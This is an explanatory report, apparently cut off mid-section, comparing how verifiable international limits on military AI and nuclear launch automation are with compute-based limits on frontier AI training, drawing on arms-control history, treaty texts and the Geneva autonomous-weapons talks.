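# How verifiable are limits on military AI compared with compute-based limits on frontier AI?

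## What makes an arms limit verifiable

Some proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict what armed forces do with it, for example by banning weapons that choose their own targets or by keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Others would restrict the development of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, by limiting the chips, data centers and computing power they need. A government considering either kind of limit has to ask whether it could tell if a rival was complying. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the verifiability of an agreement and argue that a deal's political feasibility can depend on it.

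A training cluster can be much easier to observe from outside than a weapon's autonomy. Suppose a software setting determines whether an armed drone waits for its operator to command each attack or finds and strikes targets by itself. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in both modes, so a photograph of the drone in flight would not show which mode it is in. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) lists this invisibility among the main obstacles to inspecting military AI. A training cluster, by contrast, is a building full of thousands of specialized chips that draws tens of megawatts of electricity and needs heavy cooling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes it as a physical industrial installation with promising features for monitoring. But the same cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs, and its power supply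 does not show which of them is running.

Training sets the numbers inside an AI model, called its weights, by running the model over large amounts of data. Anyone who holds the file of weights can copy it. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question or a drone's software classifies a vehicle. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. In weapons policy, a human in the loop must approve each use of force before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts on its own and can intervene if needed.

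### Monitoring, judgment and response

Verification is any process by which parties to an agreement gather and analyze information and then judge whether the others are complying, according to the definition that Mittelsteadt takes from United Nations bodies. Gathering the information is called monitoring, and it is easy to mistake for the whole process. *The Verification Issue*, a skeptical Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, complained that supporters of arms control treated the ability to observe Soviet weapons as if it were the ability to verify a treaty. One of its examples was the SS-25, a Soviet missile. The US government knew that the missile existed. The dispute was over whether the SALT II agreement on strategic arms allowed it, and Heritage held that it did not.

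A government that catches a rival cheating still has to make a political decision about how to respond. Daley therefore proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

Monitoring cannot provide certainty that a state is complying with an arms limit. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources can find some way to deceive inspectors, and so adopts a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Under this standard, verification is effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. American officials call this the Baker-Nitze test, and according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, it covers small violations that add up as well as single large ones.

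Whether monitoring is good enough depends heavily on which violations count as "militarily significant." New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, which concerns a proposed treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, notes that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secret material for 30 more would not entirely upend the strategic balance, while material for one or two would be alarming in a country that had none. The same monitoring system can therefore be good enough for one party and far too weak for another. AI has no settled threshold for a significant violation, and Daley leaves open how large an undeclared training run monitors would have to be able to detect, and how quickly. Mittelsteadt also allows that a check that fails Nitze's standard may still deter a state that cannot be confident of evading it.

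### Satellites and inspectors

A state can monitor another without the other's consent by using satellites and signals intelligence, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. Cooperative verification requires the inspected state to take part by making declarations, admitting inspectors or accepting installed devices.

During the Cold War, states relied on satellites for much of their verification because nuclear systems were large and fixed, as Chayes (2021) points out in *Arms Control and Verification*. In several treaties, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's technical means of verification or use concealment that would impede them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that this arrangement was delicate. States kept the right to frustrate intelligence gathering on matters outside the treaties, so there was no clear line between legitimate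 verification and espionage.

Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers worldwide (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the treaty needed inspectors because these missiles were smaller than the silo-based missiles covered by earlier agreements and rode on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape the satellites.

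The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, so inspectors needed another way to tell them apart. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that they used equipment that read the missiles' neutron signatures, which differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. Nobody had to open up the missile. The trade-press article argues that an AI model's weights and code give no comparable outside sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. That seems right about a model's behavior, but it is less true of the hardware the model runs on, and the same article suggests starting with computing resources because they leave a measurable footprint.

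Inspections also have weaknesses. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes an on-site inspection as essentially a snapshot of one place at one time, and the host government must agree to every element of it. A snapshot is less useful for software than for missiles, because an operator can change software after the inspector leaves. The INF inspections were also time-limited and ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the absence of inspections left the treaty vulnerable to violation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

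### Access that reassures and exposes

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms agreements are rare because the access that reassures one government also exposes the other. Arming is expensive, and rivals would often both be better off if they agreed to do less of it. Fear of secret cheating alone does not explain why they rarely agree, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal has to allow enough access to deter cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

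They formalize this as a bargaining game between state B, which might arm, and state A, which watches. In the simplest version B admits nobody and A relies on its own intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, a deal is then possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it succeeds, B gains G more than it would if the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is the most B could lose by cheating. S is the surplus the two states create by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can use it to reward B for complying. B forfeits that reward if its arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the next period.

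Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 and A has a 20% chance of detecting a failed attempt. The term in brackets is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. If better satellites raise the chance of detection to 80%, the term becomes 0.82, and with everything else fixed, a surplus about a third as large is enough to keep B from cheating. Admitting inspectors also improves detection, but what they learn may improve A's prospects in a war and worsen B's. If that shift is large enough, A does better by abandoning the deal and exploiting what it has learned.

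The historical cases fit this reasoning. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, since the ships took years to build, typically in the open, and spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted them partly because it did not want France to learn how low its stocks of war material were. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors could confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons programs only if they had access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programs and protecting Saddam. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to the sensitive sites, which senior American officials took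 as evidence of hidden weapons.

The INF talks show how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then concluded that it could not accept them at home. In the second round it narrowed its demand to a single production facility. It also devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving that facility was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. This sensor was separate from the neutron equipment that inspectors used on the SS-20 and SS-25. Everyone understood that Moscow could still hide some violations, but Washington judged the risk acceptable.

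Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries, which gives their theory a broad base. The evidence about motives is thinner on the Soviet side because internal records are harder to get. They see a possible solution in a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, though the Iraqi case shows how an adversary might infiltrate one.

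Daley sees the same problem in data centers. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. He proposes designing the check to reveal whether the country complied and as little else as possible, but he acknowledges that it is conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

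### Why some technologies are easier to limit

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology being limited. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, compare technologies by two attributes. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a deal requires. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the wider economy, which determines how much an inspector will see that is unrelated to the deal.

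Daley illustrates this with silo-based missiles and biotechnology. A missile field is large, stationary and easy to recognize. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and its plant may contain many commercial secrets. Civil nuclear power falls between the two. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and watching from outside is not enough to tell which, but an inspector inside learns little about the country's aircraft or tanks. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this separation from other military activity helps explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections.

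Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about verifying limits on AI. They expect military systems to be hard to tell from civilian ones, and the evidence of a system's purpose to be in code that no government will want foreigners to read. Daley is less pessimistic about frontier computing, which he places uneasily between missiles and biotechnology. These judgments are compatible because reading a weapon's software is a different task from counting chips in a building. Harack and colleagues argue that physical chips are easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms are. But it is still hard to establish from outside what the chips are computing, so Vaynman and Volpe's concern applies there too.

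### How much verification is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven on-site inspections of suspicious events a year. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three. Daley stresses that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical results. The two sides never agreed on a number (Arms Control Association, 2025), and the Limited Test Ban Treaty they signed instead did not cover underground tests.

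The technical worry was real. Corden traces it to a cheating scenario, first described in 1959, in which a state sets off a bomb inside a large cavity to muffle the seismic signal. How much the scenario mattered depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces such a test would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters could point to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of getting caught.

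Nancy Gallagher (1990) builds a theory of verification on this history in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, arguing that evaluating cooperation is a political problem in its own right. In her account, governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the accord and believe that workable checks will not burden them too much. Players who oppose arms control exploit the difficulties of verification to block agreements. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on nuclear testing, similarly accuses test-ban opponents of misrepresenting uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. The preface to Krass's book on verification makes the more general point that disputes over verification often conceal disputes over whether arms control is desirable at all.

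Coe and Vaynman think this puts too much weight on politics. They argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe, so hawks on one side demand more access than the other can safely give. The test-ban record suggests that politics can also be an obstacle on its own. In Gallagher's history, the Reagan administration announced that a comprehensive ban was not an American priority even if satisfactory verification were possible, so better seismometers would not have changed its position. But her evidence comes from one long negotiation, and the dispute over whether to allow seven inspections or three does not clearly favor either theory, because each inspection could be used for spying as well as for reassurance.

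Daley thinks the two difficulties will reinforce each other with AI. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Domestic opponents in the other country use those doubts to demand stricter checks, and those checks renew the fear of espionage. This is an argument by analogy, not a finding. His test case, an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs, is still useful because it raises four questions that apply to drones as well as data centers.

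The first question is what an outsider must observe to judge compliance, which may be a building, a chip, a line of code or a commander's decision. The second is who can observe it, which may be a rival with satellites, an international inspector, or only the state under suspicion. The third is what else the observation would reveal, such as a laboratory's methods or a military weakness. The fourth is how soon monitors would detect cheating. If they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent the violation, and the agreement fails Nitze's standard unless the other side can still deny the violator the benefit.

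## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. According to the fact sheet, these seven governments have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

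### What the governments promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that the leading powers affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird" because they could not see why anyone would do otherwise. The idea appears in five later texts, each with a different scope.

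| Text | Issued by | What humans keep control of |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Section 1638, defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | Execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
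| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole |

The working paper that the three Western governments submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not mention AI, as the retired US general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Both the working paper and the Nuclear Posture Review cover the steps that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out, while Section 1638 concentrates on execution. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, reads Section 1638 as going further than the other American texts. He thinks it implies a deliberate human act wherever someone decides to use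 a weapon, including when that person is a theater commander to whom the president has delegated authority.

The sentence that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima is the narrowest, since it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi considers it a success that both countries' accounts of the meeting used the same words, but he would not call the sentence an agreement.

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the broadest of these pledges. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." The resolution has no verification clause. The Assembly asked states only to inform relevant forums about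 their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security."

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the states that voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The three governments that had promised human control in their 2022 working paper opposed a text demanding it. One difference between the two texts is that the working paper lets each of the three judge which actions are "critical," whereas the resolution covers the whole system.

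Several governments again addressed human control of nuclear weapons in their national reports for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, so the American pledge remained in place after a change of government. Russia reported that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, but did not name any step that a machine may not take. France referred to the 2022 commitment.

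Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin then issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Daily Sabah reports that they promised to "engage in dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and made commitments on petroleum supplies and UN reform. Its account does not mention AI or human control of launch.

### From early warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on, order and carry out the use of nuclear weapons. In simplified form, early-warning systems detect a possible attack, staff and computers turn the warning into options, a leader authorizes a launch, and crews carry it out. A state could use AI at any of these steps without violating the wording of at least one pledge.

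In early warning, AI could sort the data from radars and satellites and flag an attack. False alarms were a danger before modern AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Soviet Union's partially automated Oko system, which malfunctioned in 1983 and reported an incoming American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. If a future officer sees only an AI system's conclusion and accepts it, a human is still in the loop. The Biden-Xi sentence does not cover early warning. The 2022 texts do cover "informing" a decision, but they do not settle how much checking a person must do to count as being in control. American officials also did not intend to keep AI out of early warning. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command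 and control, and he expects AI to be very useful in early warning. Outsiders can observe radar stations and satellites, but not the software that interprets their data.

Decision support is even harder to observe because much of it happens outside the nuclear system. Vaddi imagines AI telling a president which targets other weapons have already destroyed, or which ones matter less for the political objective. Shanahan adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An analyst could use a language model to summarize intelligence that later shapes a nuclear briefing, and the leaders who receive the briefing might never learn that AI was involved. A foreign government would then have to detect AI use that the state's own leaders didn't know about. It can observe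 mostly public statements, such as the 2025 testimony of the head of US Strategic Command that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to humans.

Time pressure can reduce the human role further. During the May 2025 conflict, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister cited by Su and colleagues. In that time, a person can do little more than accept or reject what a screen displays.

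The Soviet Union automated part of the authorization step during the Cold War. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it could not establish a communications link with the top leadership, it automatically delegated launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the leaders.

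Perimeter is a difficult case for the pledges because a person still made the final choice, but the machine determined when that person received the authority to make it. A modern version could use AI to judge whether an attack had occurred and whether the leadership was dead, and a government could still claim to have kept human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." Foreign intelligence might identify such a system's command posts and radio links, but the rule for transferring authority from one person to another would be in software and secret procedures.

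The pledges differ most clearly at the execution step. Vaddi describes a scenario in which a president approves a general war plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without further approval. This would be consistent with the Biden-Xi sentence, since a human made the original decision, but it would fit poorly with the "positive human actions" in Section 1638. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system has this capability today. Outsiders can observe more of the hardware at this step. Su and colleagues point to Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle that Russia is allegedly developing. Satellites or submarines might detect such a vehicle, but its shape would not show whether it needs a human order to attack.

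### Why inspectors could not settle the matter

A state could add an automated launch rule to existing computers, test it indoors and connect it to communications equipment that its armed forces already use, all without building a new missile or silo. This might leave some traces, such as a contract, an unusual exercise or an engineer who talks about the work. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that human sources and electronic intercepts could help a rival judge whether a claim about automation is true. But rivals get such evidence through espionage and luck, and a state that wants to prove it has not automated launch cannot produce it on request.

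Even if a state invited inspectors, they could confirm that no machine could order a launch only by reading the software that connects warning to launch and establishing that every relevant site ran the same software. They would also have to rule out a separate channel like Perimeter, which was built to work when the normal chain of command had failed. Finding no such channel in one command post would be weak evidence that there was none in another that the host had not declared.

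The same access would help an attacker. An enemy who could read the code that classifies radar signals as missiles could learn which signals it would dismiss. An enemy who knew when authority passes to a lower-level officer could work out how to delay the transfer, or how to trigger it when it should not happen. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to refuse to share source code for fear that an enemy might discover a weakness. This transparency-security trade-off is especially severe for nuclear command software because it controls the whole arsenal. A government might tolerate a visit to one missile factory, as in the INF Treaty, because inspectors would learn little about the rest of its forces.

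A state could also comply for years, then switch on an automated system in the first hours of a crisis. The first unmistakable sign of a violation might be the launch itself, which is far too late to meet Nitze's standard.

### Partial measures

Governments could still take smaller steps, though most would improve safety more than they would prove compliance. The easiest is to exchange documents on doctrine. A rival can compare the written doctrine with military exercises and procurement, but the doctrine alone does not show whether the armed forces would follow it in a war.

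Shared definitions would at least make clear what counts as a breach. According to Su and colleagues, nuclear command, control and communications in China refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, decision-making and directing forces. The two governments could therefore sign the same pledge but apply it to different systems. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

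In September 2026, two participants in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed ways to address this gap. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to define meaningful human control jointly, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. He also proposes explicitly banning AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

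Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that a strange operation was accidental or still under investigation. What the caller said would also be unverified, and the hotline would help only if the other government answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023.

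Physical controls are easier to demonstrate. Under a two-person rule, a launch requires separate actions by two people, such as turning two keys. Permissive action links are devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right codes. A host could show a rival how such a device works on a sample launcher, perhaps one without a warhead. It could also demonstrate a one-way data link, which is hardware that lets information pass in only one direction. The link could carry sensor data to an AI system while giving that system no path back through the same link to the launch equipment. An engineer can test this on a workbench. But the rival would still have to trust the host's claim that every launcher has the same controls and that no other cable, radio or command post bypasses them. A two-person rule also does little to prevent a launch based on a false warning if both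 officers believe it.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks," which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The nuclear powers could usefully compare design principles. Proving to a rival that a firebreak works would be harder, because it would probably be software inside the command system and the rival would need to examine how it could fail. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. National auditors with security clearances could do the audits, but a rival would have to trust their verdict, and foreign auditors would need the access that makes inspection so dangerous.

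Domestic law is partly visible from abroad. Anyone can read Section 1638 and the bill that members of Congress introduced in 2023 to forbid spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Foreign governments can follow the hearings and see whether Congress changes the law, but they cannot see the classified programs that the law governs. This evidence is likely to be stronger for a state with an independent legislature and press than for one where the same leadership writes the rules, commands the forces and controls what the public learns.

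### The value of a promise nobody can check

An unverified pledge can hold if states have their own reasons to keep it. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, the left-hand side is what a cheating state would lose when its rival finds out. If an automated launch system stays secret even after it is working, that side falls to zero. The state then complies only if automation costs it at least as much as it expects to gain (k ≥ δλG).

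For most nuclear powers, the drawbacks of automating launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. A malfunction or a hacker could start a nuclear war, and leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over such a decision. McGuire argues that the United States would gain very little. Automation would spare the president a few extremely stressful minutes, but the country already has plans for surviving a strike on its leadership and expects its officers to obey a valid order. Vaddi adds that nuclear use is inherently a political decision, and that leaders from very different systems have had strong incentives to avoid using nuclear weapons.

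These reasons are weaker for a state that distrusts its own chain of command or fears losing its leaders in a first strike. McGuire thinks this is why Moscow turned to automation. The pledge is therefore most believable from governments that had little wish to automate anyway. Even in the United States the question is not entirely settled, since Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the country needs its own dead hand.

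A public commitment can help when a government has reasons both for and against automating nuclear launch. It gives officials and legislators something to cite against proposals to automate, and a government that openly abandons it will have to explain itself abroad. Schwartz and Horowitz favor a legally binding multilateral ban on automated launch for this reason, even though they think compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. They also want each signatory to write the ban into domestic law. Other treaties have prohibited weapons without using inspectors to check compliance.

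Critics mainly object that the pledges guard against the wrong danger. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a machine seizing control of the arsenal is a smaller risk than errors that spread through complex systems, or people who trust a computer too much or do not have time to question it. Both can happen with a human in the loop, so a promise to keep one there may create "a false sense of security." Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report a similar concern among advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The advisers thought that a human in the loop may be necessary but is not enough if AI has made that person's information unreliable.

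Saltini and Pan would replace the pledge with a numerical safety target, like those used to regulate nuclear power plants. Governments might agree, for example, to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Each would estimate its risk with an event tree, which traces how a fault could pass through successive safeguards. Suppose an AI system falsely reports an attack once in ten years. Automatic cross-checks miss 1 in 1,000 such reports, operators miss 1 in 100 of those that get through, and leaders would act on 1 in 10 of those that reach them. The risk of an accidental launch is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million per year. If operators come to trust the system and miss 1 in 10 instead, the risk is ten times higher, even though the same people are still in the loop.

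This is a better way for a government to think about its own system, but it does not seem easier to verify. A rival would need to know the failure rates of the warning network, which are among the facts an attacker would most like to have. There have also been too few nuclear crises to estimate how leaders behave in them. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

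The criticism of the pledges is strong because militaries seem to be adopting AI mainly in areas the pledges do not cover. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Shanahan worries about adjacent systems of this kind. A government could keep its promise about the launch order in good faith and still use AI that gives its leader a badly distorted picture of an attack.

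### Threatening to automate

A state might also want its rivals to believe that it has given up control. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power often lack credibility because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine appears unable to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 sitting members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the British public. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that an automated system would launch the attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the rest read that humans controlled the launch as usual. The researchers then asked respondents whether the threat was credible and whether they would respect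 Russia's red line.

Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. Among the parliamentarians, it raised support for backing down by nine points, even though they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates and more worried about a machine that nobody could bargain with.

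The parliamentary result is particularly uncertain. If the researchers split about 100 members evenly between the two versions, a nine-point difference would be four or five people. The scenario also presented the automated system's existence as fact, but a real government would have to decide whether to believe Moscow. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the effects are modest and that convincing an adversary would be difficult.

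The difficulty of verifying human control gives states an incentive to bluff. A state could falsely claim to have automated its arsenal and gain some of the coercive benefit without the risk of an accidental war. Its rivals could not easily disprove the claim, for the same reasons that they could not confirm a promise of human control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the threat might work even if rivals do not fully believe it, because a reasonable chance that it is true could be enough to make a government hesitate.

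A state has to announce a system to coerce others with it, so it breaks its pledge publicly, even if the system does not exist. Outsiders would have much less warning if a government built a system like Perimeter only to guarantee retaliation and kept it secret.

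## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the problem of defining autonomy

Few governments could build an automated nuclear launch system, but many could build or buy drones that attack without an operator's command. Governments have been discussing limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

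Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identified two main disagreements, over what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control over one. Both affect verification, because an inspector cannot look for a banned weapon until governments agree on what it is.

### How the talks reached a two-year mandate

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, where state delegations negotiate. The review conference of December 2021 told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked the group for a set of elements for an instrument, without prejudging whether it would be a treaty or something weaker.

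The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized them a week later in a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Software produced the transcript, which is not an official record. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that the laws of war apply to it, require human judgment and control, and set out measures on risk and accountability. The chair did not mention international verification.

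The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft, would have states review the legality of their own weapons, test them and investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. It encourages governments to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and with regard for national security and commercial secrets. It does not provide for declarations, inspections or an international body to judge compliance.

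The chair also removed a draft paragraph calling for states to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He removed it on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The removal matters for verification because inspectors traditionally count factories and stockpiles. The remaining text concentrates on how armed forces use these weapons, which is hard to observe before a war.

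The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. The General Assembly had passed an earlier resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

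These majorities could not overcome the consensus rule. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate," so the conference settled on "develop." The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. Anews reports that their task covers how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states implement those laws, along with "other possible measures." Verification could fall under that last phrase, but Anews mentions no requirement that the experts consider it.

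Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The mandate goes further than the 2021 one because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia would therefore have to change its position for a binding text to be agreed, and change it much more for a text with inspections.

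### Four definitions

The table paraphrases four definitions that have shaped the debate: a position the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2021, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 as revised in 2023, a position paper China submitted in 2018, and the expert group's characterization.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous |
|---|---|
| Red Cross | It selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors trigger the strike by matching a general target profile. |
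| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. |
| China | It is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. |
| Expert group | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. |

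China's definition is by far the narrowest, because a weapon has to meet all five conditions. In 2022 China proposed using the same list to identify "unacceptable" weapons and letting states keep others that remained under human control. Few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately, so a ban on this basis would do little to restrict them.

The other three definitions look alike, but governments disagree about what the verbs cover, and "select" is the hardest to interpret. Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley. The officer has selected a type of target and a place, and the drone selects the tank. The American directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The drone's classification therefore depends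 on whether the tanks in the valley are such a group.

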